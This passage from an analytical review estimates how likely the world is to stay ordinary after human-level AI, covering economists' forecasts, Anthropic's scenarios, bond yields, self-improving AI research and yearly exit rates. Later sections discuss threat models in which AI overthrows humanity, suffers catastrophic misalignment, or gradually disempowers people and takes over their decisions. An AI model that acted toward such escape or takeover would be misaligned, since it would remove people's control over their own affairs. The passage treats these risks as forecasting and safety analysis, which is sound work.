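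Cunningham rejects the bottleneck argument because, he says, AGI in his sense hasn't arrived if some tasks still need people. He is right about human tasks, so the argument is much weaker after HLMI than after AI that can do most office work. But he accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth. If such inputs had a tenth of the weight and nobody could expand them, the same formula would cap output at ten times its starting level even after HLMI. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Growth could also be fast before output reached a ceiling. An economy that reached a tenfold ceiling in five years would grow by an average of 58% a year.

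### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the US economy under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and can run robots in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The researchers reminded participants that the scenarios described capabilities and that adoption could lag behind.

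On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth in 2045–2049, with a range from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile.

| Group | People | Growth, all things considered | Growth after rapid progress | Range after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
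| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

All of these medians are far below 30%. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual forecasts into one distribution, 90% of the probability lay below growth of 8.4%. By the growth test, that puts the ordinary share above 90% twenty years after a powerful trigger, at least for the United States. The work test gives a slightly lower figure. The economists' median forecast was that 55% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62%, but their forecasts implied roughly a 14% chance that the rate would be below 45%. With unemployment at 10%, a participation rate of 45% would leave about four in ten adults in work.

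Their written reasons resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's. The most common was that earlier technologies took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so before.

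Cunningham finds these forecasts hard to believe. The rapid scenario is close to his definition of AGI, and it describes AI in 2030, with another twenty years of progress to come. Yet the economists expected it to add only about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, compared with the slow scenario. Some defended moderate forecasts by saying that AGI could either raise or lower output, but Cunningham replies that they should then have given much wider ranges. The 10th-percentile forecast was slightly higher with rapid progress than without it, so the economists don't seem to have expected much extra risk of a slump.

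Under the bottleneck formula, these forecasts imply little automation. An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year makes output about 45% larger after 25 years. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI would produce that gain by doing unlimited amounts of 31% of tasks if workers stayed in their current tasks, or only 17% if the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. In the scenario, AI is better than people at most tasks by 2030. For the median forecast to be right, either companies must leave most of that ability unused for two decades, or AI must do the tasks in limited amounts. The economists seem to have expected something between the two, since they thought AI would assist with 62% of working hours by 2050.

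There are reasons to give the survey less weight than its size suggests. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (about 3%) finished it, perhaps because it took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. Neither the respondents nor those who forecast explosive growth have seen an economy with such AI.

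### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance (a measure of spread) in the economists' growth forecasts by source. Disagreement about AI progress accounted for only 0.3% of the variance for both 2030 and 2050. Disagreement about how fast the economy would grow given the same AI progress accounted for 16.1% for 2030 and 19.4% for 2050. The rest of the variance for 2030, about 84%, came from the uncertainty each economist expressed about their own forecast.

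On this evidence, better forecasts of AI would do little to settle the argument. An estimate of the probability that the world stays ordinary already assumes that advanced AI has arrived, so it depends almost entirely on how the economy would grow afterward, which is what economists disagree about most.

The 0.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the economists thought rapid progress would raise growth by only about a percentage point compared with their overall forecast. When the scenarios differ so little in their effects, disagreement about which one will happen can't add much to the spread. The calculation also grouped the slow and moderate scenarios together, and two people who both imagined "rapid" progress may have had different AI in mind. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this last problem but think it was probably small, judging by the written reasons.

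### Anthropic's extreme scenario

Korinek and colleagues' paper comes from Anthropic, an AI company whose models are part of what the paper describes, but the views are the economists' own. It gives three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI makes the economy 1.6% larger than it would otherwise have been. The figure is 8.3% in the substantial scenario and 32% in the extreme one.

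In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages for builders, electricians and other workers outside the AI-exposed occupations are 34% higher.

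By comparison, the median economist in Karger's study expected growth of 3.3% a year in 2025–2029 even with rapid progress. This doesn't contradict the 15% figure, which is the rate at the end of the period, not the average. Korinek and colleagues also attach no probabilities to their scenarios, which show what would follow from different assumptions. Someone could accept their model completely and still think the extreme scenario has a 1% chance.

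Even this extreme world would pass the growth test, with growth at half the usual threshold, and most adults would still have jobs. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that the scenario has no historical precedent. A test that counts it as ordinary is probably too lenient for most purposes. Passing in 2030 would also be little evidence that the world would pass in 2035. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

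Recent economic data can't show which scenario has begun, because the scenarios differ little until after 2027. Anthropic's economists told Axios that the economy's path could become clear in the next year or two, although other economic shocks might hide the early signs.

The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* reports that Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require extraordinarily fast adoption and AI that improves itself. The model includes little of this self-improvement. Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% in all three scenarios, because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound because they left out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

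### Does AI research feed on itself?

AI already helps researchers build better AI, but progress won't necessarily accelerate as a result, because new ideas may get harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

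Whether AI progress accelerates by itself depends on the product of three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI improves, and how much AI improves when algorithms do. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

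To estimate the loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, or about 0.6 of what the loop would need. However, they think the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

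A loop weaker than 1 can still speed up AI progress substantially. In a simple version of the model, a loop of strength s multiplies the growth that comes from adding people and chips by 1/(1 − s). At 0.6, AI progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop, and at 0.9 it is ten times as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise concludes that rapid progress can happen without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Self-amplification can also end when research becomes harder. If companies share their improvements, the whole field can cross the threshold even though no single company has.

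Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why an acceleration might stop early or never reach the wider economy. AI may be best at problems where it can easily check the answer, such as making code run faster. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. AI could also become superhuman at improving algorithms without becoming much better at the work most companies need. Progress so far has also depended on ever more chips, and power and capital may run short. On the other hand, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and the 0.6 doesn't include this loop.

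The 9% is too rough to rely on heavily, since the companies publish little of the necessary data. But if it is roughly right, AI research in 2026 isn't yet in a runaway loop, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that much stronger AI will follow the trigger within months. If the loop passed 1, the ordinary share would fall mainly because the world would have less time to adapt before stronger AI arrived. Output would still depend on how quickly people put that AI to work.

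### Whether the models would still apply

Critics of this literature object that economists change a few numbers but keep the basic structure of today's economy. Standard models treat humans as the only consumers, but AI systems might own capital and spend it on their own goals. The models also take people's preferences as given, but a far more capable AI might change what people want, much as parents shape the wishes of a five-year-old. Finally, the models treat property as secure, although ownership is often just a database entry and lasts only as long as a state is able and willing to enforce it.

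The critics also dispute the familiar argument that people will always have something worth selling because even the most capable worker can't do everything at once. An AI can start another copy of itself, so it has less reason to leave any work to people. Human labour might keep some value and still pay far less than anyone could live on. Restrepo's proof that total wages wouldn't fall depends on workers being able to withdraw to an AI-free zone, which would require land that nobody could take from them.

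One calculation of how much this should lower confidence in the models supposes that a model depends on ten crucial assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

This figure is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and they probably aren't. For example, a government strong enough to protect property could also protect people from manipulation. If the ten assumptions were either all true or all false, the chance that they all hold would be 60%. The calculation also treats the conclusion as wrong if any assumption is false. If each false assumption had only a one in five chance of overturning the conclusion, the conclusion would have a 0.92^10, or about 43%, chance of holding. Some false assumptions may hardly matter. For example, if AIs were consumers, factories would have more customers, which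 is no reason to expect slower growth.

The 0.6% is also not the probability that the model's forecast comes true, because a forecast can be right for reasons that the model leaves out. If a model is unreliable, a forecaster should return towards their earlier belief, such as a probability based on history. This applies to the economists' 3.5% as much as to explosive growth.

But these failures also bear on the probability that the world stays ordinary, because a world where AI systems own much of the capital, reshape what people want or take their property has changed even if output grows at a familiar rate. If there is a serious chance of any of these, the probability that humans stay in control must be lower than the probability of familiar growth.

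## What interest rates imply

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term interest rates can help forecast transformative AI. They consider two forms of it: AI that pushes world growth above 30% a year, and AI that causes human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future or expect to die soon. If either belief spread, fewer people would lend, more would want to borrow, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise.

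Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today, and extinction would make shares worthless.

### The rule and an example

In its simplest form, the rule behind the argument is:

r = δ + γg + h

- r is the real interest rate per year.
- δ (delta) is impatience, or how much less people value a benefit because it comes a year later.
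- γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's spending halves the value of another dollar to them. If γ is 2, the value falls to a quarter.
- g is the yearly growth of spending per person.
- h is the yearly probability of extinction.

Suppose δ is 1%, γ is 1, spending grows by an ordinary 2% a year and there is no risk of extinction. Then r is 3%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that growth in a given year will be 30%, in which case r would be 31%. The correct way to combine the two cases is to average their discount factors, which give the value today of a dollar due in a year. With continuous compounding, that dollar is worth 97.0 cents if growth is ordinary (e^−0.03) and 73.3 cents if it is explosive (e^−0.31). The weighted average is 94.7 cents, which corresponds to a rate of about 5.5%, compared with 5.8% from averaging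 the rates themselves.

A 2.5% yearly risk of extinction would also raise the rate from 3% to 5.5%. The rate alone therefore can't show whether investors expect to become much richer or to die. This makes little difference to the probability that the world stays ordinary, because either outcome would transform it.

The effect is much smaller when the 10% applies once to the whole future rather than again each year. Suppose growth either stays at 2% for thirty years or jumps to 30% after twenty. The table shows the yield on a bond that pays once, at the end of the thirty years.

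| Probability of the jump | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A bond that pays a dollar in thirty years is worth about 41 cents today if growth stays ordinary, but only 2.5 cents if it explodes. Nearly all of the bond's price therefore comes from the ordinary futures. Even if the bond were worthless in a tenth of all futures, its yield would rise by only 0.35 percentage points, so long-term interest rates would look much the same whether investors gave explosive growth a one in ten chance or no chance.

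Past data give the rule some support. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and found a similar link using economic forecasts from 89 countries. Earlier studies, many of them using short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative link. None of these countries has ever grown by 30% a year, so the data can't show whether the rule would hold at that speed.

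### Yields in late 2026

The yields on TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, directly measure long-term real interest rates. On 23 November 2026, they were 2.58% for five-year bonds, 2.78% for ten-year bonds and 3.19% for thirty-year bonds, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report.

These rates are high by recent standards. The Treasury sold a new 30-year inflation-protected bond (TIPS) at a real yield of 2.473% in February, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026). It sold more 30-year TIPS in August at 2.973%, the highest yield in nearly 25 years according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Ten-year TIPS sold at 2.903% in November, the highest since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

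A 30-year yield of 3.19% is far below the 12.3% in the table, so investors as a group are not certain of explosive growth within twenty years. The probability they do assign to it is much harder to infer, because it depends on what the yield would be if everyone expected an ordinary world. If that yield is 3%, as in the example, and the bond is worthless in transformed worlds, the implied probability of transformation is about 6%. If ordinary growth is 1.5% instead of 2%, the ordinary yield is 2.5% and the implied probability is about 19%. If growth is 2% but γ is 2, the ordinary yield is 5%, so no probability of transformation can explain the lower actual yield. Economists don't know γ nearly well enough to choose between these cases.

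Many other things move yields too. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026) point to heavy government borrowing, spending on AI data centres, and the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. Large technology companies are also selling long-term bonds, which compete with government bonds for buyers. Real yields also rose in November because traders expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its rate in December to fight inflation.

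In March 2026, the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates. By May, the Reuters columnist Dolan wrote in *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world* that they might be. Strategists at the bank ING later attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and roughly 70% of that fifth to hopes of faster growth, according to the Financial Express article *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*.

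Together, those two figures attribute about 14% of the rise to AI growth hopes. The 30-year real yield rose by about 0.7 percentage points between the February auction and late November, so the same share of that rise would be 0.1 points. With γ at 1, investors would demand an extra 0.1 points if they expected AI to add 0.1 points to growth every year, or if they thought transformation had become three percentage points more likely. ING's explanation concerns productivity, which fits the first reading better, but both would raise the yield by the same amount.

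### What happens when a new model comes out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) avoid the problem of the unknown ordinary yield with an event study, measuring only how yields change when AI companies release new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi tracked bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, and used a regression to account for overlapping windows. They then repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often chance alone would produce such large movements.

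Yields fell around the releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. Under the rule, yields should have risen if new models made explosive growth or extinction seem closer. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

To separate good news about AI progress from bad, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their expected date for general AI. The date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13, and yields fell clearly only around the first group. With a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side, random dates matched that result less than 1% of the time, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once. A second test, which shifts the yields in time, gives 3%. With the longer window, the two figures rise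 to 4% and 12%, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

Andrews and Farboodi's first published results, based on releases in 2023 and 2024, also showed falling yields. More than half of the dates in the newer version are from 2025, and when those dates are analyzed alone, yields still fall around good news, though the estimate is less precise. This is the closest thing so far to a replication on new data. In a 2026 follow-up that Andrews and Farboodi cite, Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. His study builds on their work, so it is not independent confirmation, and the difference between closed and open-weight models also needs explaining. Oddly, neither the S&P 500 share index nor the share price of Nvidia, whose chips several of these companies use, moved clearly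 at the same time.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. They use "transformative" to mean having a large and lasting effect on living standards, a much weaker condition than 30% growth.

Using a simple model with γ set to 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or some mix of the two. An extreme outcome could be an existential disaster or a world so rich that money no longer matters. Taken literally, the second reading means that good news about AI made investors more confident of an ordinary future. But over 30 releases the falls would add up to 2.93 points, so around the time ChatGPT appeared, investors would have to have put the yearly chance of an extreme outcome at 2.93% or more. That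 is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large.

A change in the risk of extinction can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary government bonds and TIPS would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone would leave the ratio of their prices the same, but the ratio changed at long maturities.

Other explanations don't require anyone to expect lower growth. Wealthy people save more of their income, so if AI makes them richer, they may buy more bonds and push yields down. Faster growth could also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, although the price of insurance against a US default didn't move as this would suggest.

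Caleb Maresca offers a third explanation in a paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI automates most human labour and raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who rely on wages may become poorer and want to save. In an earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to build up wealth before AI arrives because wealth will determine how much of the AI they control. One-year rates then rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. If plausible models can predict either a rise or a fall in rates, a fall of a tenth of a percentage point can't show what investors believe about AI.

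### What a low rate leaves open

In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They said this could mean either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The second possibility is a common objection to the method, because investors may never have thought about the question.

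The claim that bond investors ignore AI is less convincing by late 2026, since banks publish estimates of AI's effect on yields and bonds seem to react to new models. However, the banks write about productivity, and an investor can study that carefully without considering 30% growth or human extinction. Better-informed traders could correct bond prices, but mainly for growth. A trader who expects explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds and profit when others come to agree, while one who expects extinction has to profit before it happens.

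Chow and colleagues' argument requires only that people who fear extinction save less, not that anyone win that bet. But fear of a disaster short of extinction can have the opposite effect. If an engineered disease killed half of humanity and the government survived, its bonds might still pay, and a safe payment is especially valuable to people who have lost almost everything else. Fear of such a disaster can therefore lower yields and hide the effect of a simultaneous fear of extinction.

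Even the link between growth and interest rates is less simple than the rule implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new products as well as more of the old ones, people may have a reason to save for things they can't yet buy, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to their lives.

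Some transformations would hardly affect yields. If people gradually lost control of their governments to AI while the economy grew by 2% a year, neither g nor h would change, and the rule would still give 3%. Bond prices also contain almost no information about an upheaval that investors expect in 2070, because the longest TIPS on sale in 2026 mature in 2056. That is only 14 years after 2042, the year by which AI researchers now give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving.

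Finally, a bond price is not conditional on the trigger. A low yield may mean that traders expect an ordinary world after HLMI, or that they don't expect HLMI before the bond matures. As with Wildeford's forecast, the ordinary share therefore depends on how likely the trigger is. Using the 6% from the earlier example, and assuming that neither explosive growth nor extinction can happen without HLMI, the ordinary share is 90% if traders give HLMI a 60% chance of arriving within thirty years, but 40% if they give it a 10% chance. The chance traders have in mind can't be inferred from bond prices. A survey of AI researchers could supply a figure, but traders may disagree with the researchers about when HLMI will arrive.

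## How long an ordinary world would last

Most of the evidence so far concerns the first few decades after the AI breakthrough, and bond prices provide almost no evidence about later ones. Many people who expect some ordinary years also think such a world would be unstable and eventually turn into a utopia, a dictatorship or a disaster. If they are right, the probability that the world is still ordinary could be high after ten years and close to zero after a hundred.

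### The exit rate

A simple model of this objection gives an ordinary world the same chance of ending every year, called the exit rate. If the exit rate is h, the share of worlds that are still ordinary after T years is:

ordinary share = e^(−hT)

Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, because an old atom is no more likely to decay this year than a new one.

| Exit rate | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
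|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% a year | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% a year | 61% | 8% | Under 1% |

A 1% yearly risk is easy to ignore, but over a century it ends nearly two-thirds of ordinary worlds.

The formula can also turn a forecast into an annual exit rate, so that forecasts with different horizons can be compared. The record of past inventions gave an ordinary share of 82% after fifty years, which corresponds to an exit rate of about 0.4% a year. AI researchers thought there was a 20% chance that technological progress would not speed up dramatically within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If such a speedup would end the ordinary world, their answer corresponds to an exit rate of about 5.4% a year, more than thirteen times the rate for past inventions.

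Their answer for the first two years, 80%, corresponds to a rate of 11% a year, so no single rate fits both of their answers. When the rate changes over time, hT becomes the sum of the yearly rates. Suppose the rate is 1% for ten years, 5% for the next twenty while much stronger AI arrives, and 0.5% after that. The ordinary share is then 90% after ten years, 33% after thirty and 23% after a hundred. A forecast based only on the first ten years would badly underestimate the danger of the next twenty. Extending the 5% rate over the whole century would be too pessimistic, since it would leave an ordinary share of almost zero.

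### Why an average rate misleads

Usually nobody knows the exit rate, and averaging the possible rates gives the wrong estimate of how long an ordinary world would last. Suppose a forecaster thinks an ordinary world is equally likely to be sturdy, with an exit rate of 0.1%, or fragile, with a rate of 5%. The average rate is 2.55%.

| Method | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
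| Average the two ordinary shares (correct) | 80% | 52% | 46% |
| Use the average rate (wrong) | 77% | 28% | 8% |

The two methods give nearly the same answer after ten years, but after a century the correct answer is almost six times the wrong one. The 46% of worlds that remain by then are almost all sturdy.

A long-range forecast therefore depends mainly on the probability that a sturdy ordinary world exists. Raising the fragile rate from 5% to 20% would lower the forecast probability that the world is still ordinary after a century only from 46% to 45%. Lowering the chance of a sturdy world from 50% to 25% would halve the forecast to 23%.

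Ordinary years are also evidence that the world is sturdy. After twenty of these years, the chance that it is sturdy rises from 50% to 73%, and the expected exit rate falls from 2.55% to about 1.4%. After fifty years the rate is about 0.5%. It falls because most fragile worlds have stopped being ordinary by then, not because either kind of world has become safer. This reasoning fails if the danger changes, so twenty calm years with weak AI would be poor evidence about the first year with much stronger AI.

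### Stronger AI

An ordinary world would end most directly if somebody built better AI. In the 2023 forum thread *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, one commenter imagined that the first AGIs would be bundles of narrow systems, none of which could overthrow humanity. Greg Colbourn replied in October 2024 that this seemed "a very unstable equilibrium". He argued that if just one of the narrow systems matched a leading researcher at AI engineering, its owners could run millions of copies of it, which would soon produce superintelligence.

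Colbourn's argument about bundles of narrow AIs also applies to any other world that stays ordinary only because its AI is limited. Another commenter, titotal, thought AGI would most likely turn out impressive but error-prone, and so unable to take over the world. A third, Prometheus, replied that "the game doesn't end after one turn", because somebody else could go on to build an AGI without those flaws. In the same thread, Evan Murphy put the risk of massively catastrophic misalignment below 20% if a relatively cautious company built AGI first and could stop everyone else from building it, and above 50% if it could not stop them.

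The argument gives a convincing reason why the exit rate can't be zero. A limit on AI has to hold for every developer, every year, and a single failure could be enough to end the ordinary world. But the argument gives no figure for the rate. If the remaining obstacles are hard, developers might need decades to overcome them, and the time needed would depend heavily on whether AI speeds up AI research.

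*From AGI to ASI* suggests that society may face a series of transformative changes rather than a single step when human-level AI arrives. To last, an ordinary world would have to survive all of them. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each change, and those chances were independent, it would have a 59% chance of surviving five.

### Dangerous abilities at falling prices

Even if the most advanced AI stopped improving, the world could still become more dangerous, because existing abilities would get cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold every year. At a fourfold rate, a task that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford a project that only a government or a very large company can afford now.

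Suppose that ten organisations have the means to do something catastrophic with AI, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of doing it, by accident or on purpose. The exit rate from this source alone is about 0.1% a year. If the number of organisations grows to a thousand and nothing else changes, it is about 10%.

Defenders would also benefit from the fall in prices. *From AGI to ASI* mentions an AI project that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Software companies can send out a repair within days, but nobody can do that for the human immune system, so cheap AI probably favours defenders more in computing than in biology. Attackers also need materials, laboratories and skilled people, which don't get four times cheaper each year. The saving may be smaller than the estimate suggests, because attackers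 and defenders may both need the newest and most expensive models to compete with each other.

### Handing over decisions

An ordinary world could also end without an attack or an accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of civilisation step by step, even if AI improves smoothly and no AI system tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present. They attribute this partly to people's deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies, but more to the fact that these systems can't function without people. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy's output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even the cruellest regimes depended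 on people, which limited what they could do and how long they could last.

AI that replaces human labour would remove this dependence. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Competition would speed up the replacement. A company that insisted on human approval for every investment would lose business and investors to a faster one that let AI decide. Young people would also have less reason to train for work that AI might soon do, which would make employers rely on AI even more.

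Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now, thanks to welfare payments or shares in AI companies, but they make fewer and fewer decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food and housing in a rich economy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

The relative form is especially hard to fit into the exit-rate model. Incomes rise, nobody is killed, and elections may take place on schedule, so there is no particular year in which the world stops being ordinary. The yearly risk isn't constant either, since each loss of influence makes the next one harder to prevent. To include this path, a forecaster needs a test for it, such as whether a government elected on a promise to switch off certain AI systems could do so.

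Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice the change and still fail to stop it, because the pressures in one part of society spread to the others. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing workers could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on changing public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this reply inadequate. He objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He also cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares military technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Jedlička therefore expects AI's effects on society to branch, reverse or break off suddenly, whereas the gradual scenarios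 show a steady decline.

The criticism is fair, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and argue that it would fail. Neither side offers a way to measure how strong the resistance would be. People would probably resist most where they lost something visible, such as their jobs, and least where they gave up decisions voluntarily because a machine's advice was better.

Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI. It could happen before the AI arrives. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. If he is right, the ordinary world is less likely to end gradually and more likely to end in open conflict.

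### What could make an ordinary world last

Technical obstacles might keep AI from getting much stronger. *From AGI to ASI* describes seven possible bottlenecks after AGI, including shortages of training data, rising costs and research that gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. It suggests a possible remedy for each, but leaves open whether the bottlenecks would halt progress for years or only slow it.

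The limit on spending is the easiest to check. Investment in computing hardware for AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, and ten more years at that rate would multiply it by about 9,500. Companies already invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, so annual spending would reach many times today's world output. Unless the economy grows explosively, spending growth has to slow. But by the same paper's estimates, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective computing power by about 4.5 each year.

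A less familiar obstacle is what the paper calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words. A model trained on as much text as today's, but only on science from before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. An AI that needed new concepts might have to get them from physical experiments, which would limit it to the speed of chemical reactions and cell growth. However, the paper adds that large groups of AIs might far surpass human abilities even if each AI stayed near the human level.

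Research also seems to take more and more people to keep up the same pace. Improving computer chips at the historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many scientists takes a generation. But a company with human-level AI researchers could run 18 times as many copies within hours or weeks, by taking computing power from other work or installing more. This obstacle may therefore disappear once AI is good enough to do research, except where the research depends on slow experiments.

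Obstacles that only slow AI progress can still raise the ordinary share considerably. If stronger AI contributes 4% a year to the exit rate and obstacles cut this to 2%, the share after fifty years rises from 14% to 37%. After a century it rises only from 2% to 14%, so an ordinary world that lasts that long probably requires AI progress to stop almost completely. Even a complete stop would leave the dangers from cheaper AI and from the gradual loss of human influence.

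Governments could also stop AI progress deliberately. Large accidents might make further development politically impossible even if it were still technically feasible, and *From AGI to ASI* cites evidence that the public would support regulation even if it meant losing some of AI's benefits. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. The usual objection is that development would move to countries with weaker rules. States that adopt powerful technologies tend to expand at the expense of those that don't, so a government that fears its rivals may refuse to stop even if it would prefer that every country stopped.

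Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for lasting restraint under such rivalry. No country has used one in war since 1945. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for those 81 years would have been 44%. At 3.7% a year, it would have been only 5%. The record is good evidence against a very high yearly risk, but we can't tell from it whether the risk was 1% or 0.1%.

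AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make restraint harder. Companies make money by running AI systems, while a stored bomb earns its owner nothing. Bombs also need rare materials that inspectors can track, although the most advanced AI needs large data centres that are difficult to hide. The nuclear powers built tens of thousands of weapons, and their restraint was mostly in not using them. That kind of restraint would be of little use if AI became dangerous as soon as somebody built it.

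AI might also make institutions last longer. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that, with AGI, an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. Its founders could store a detailed record of those goals in many places, with error correction to keep the copies identical. AI officials that never aged could check their own decisions against the record, and the institution could replace any official that had drifted from it. Karnofsky, who used a similar idea in a series of essays, calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*.

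To keep a world ordinary for a century, a constitution would need far less than a million years of stability. But the methods that make it stable could protect a dictatorship just as well as free elections, and an institution strong enough to resist every threat might also resist the people it was supposed to serve. The world would then look ordinary even though humans had already lost the ability to change its direction.

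### The pauses of 2026

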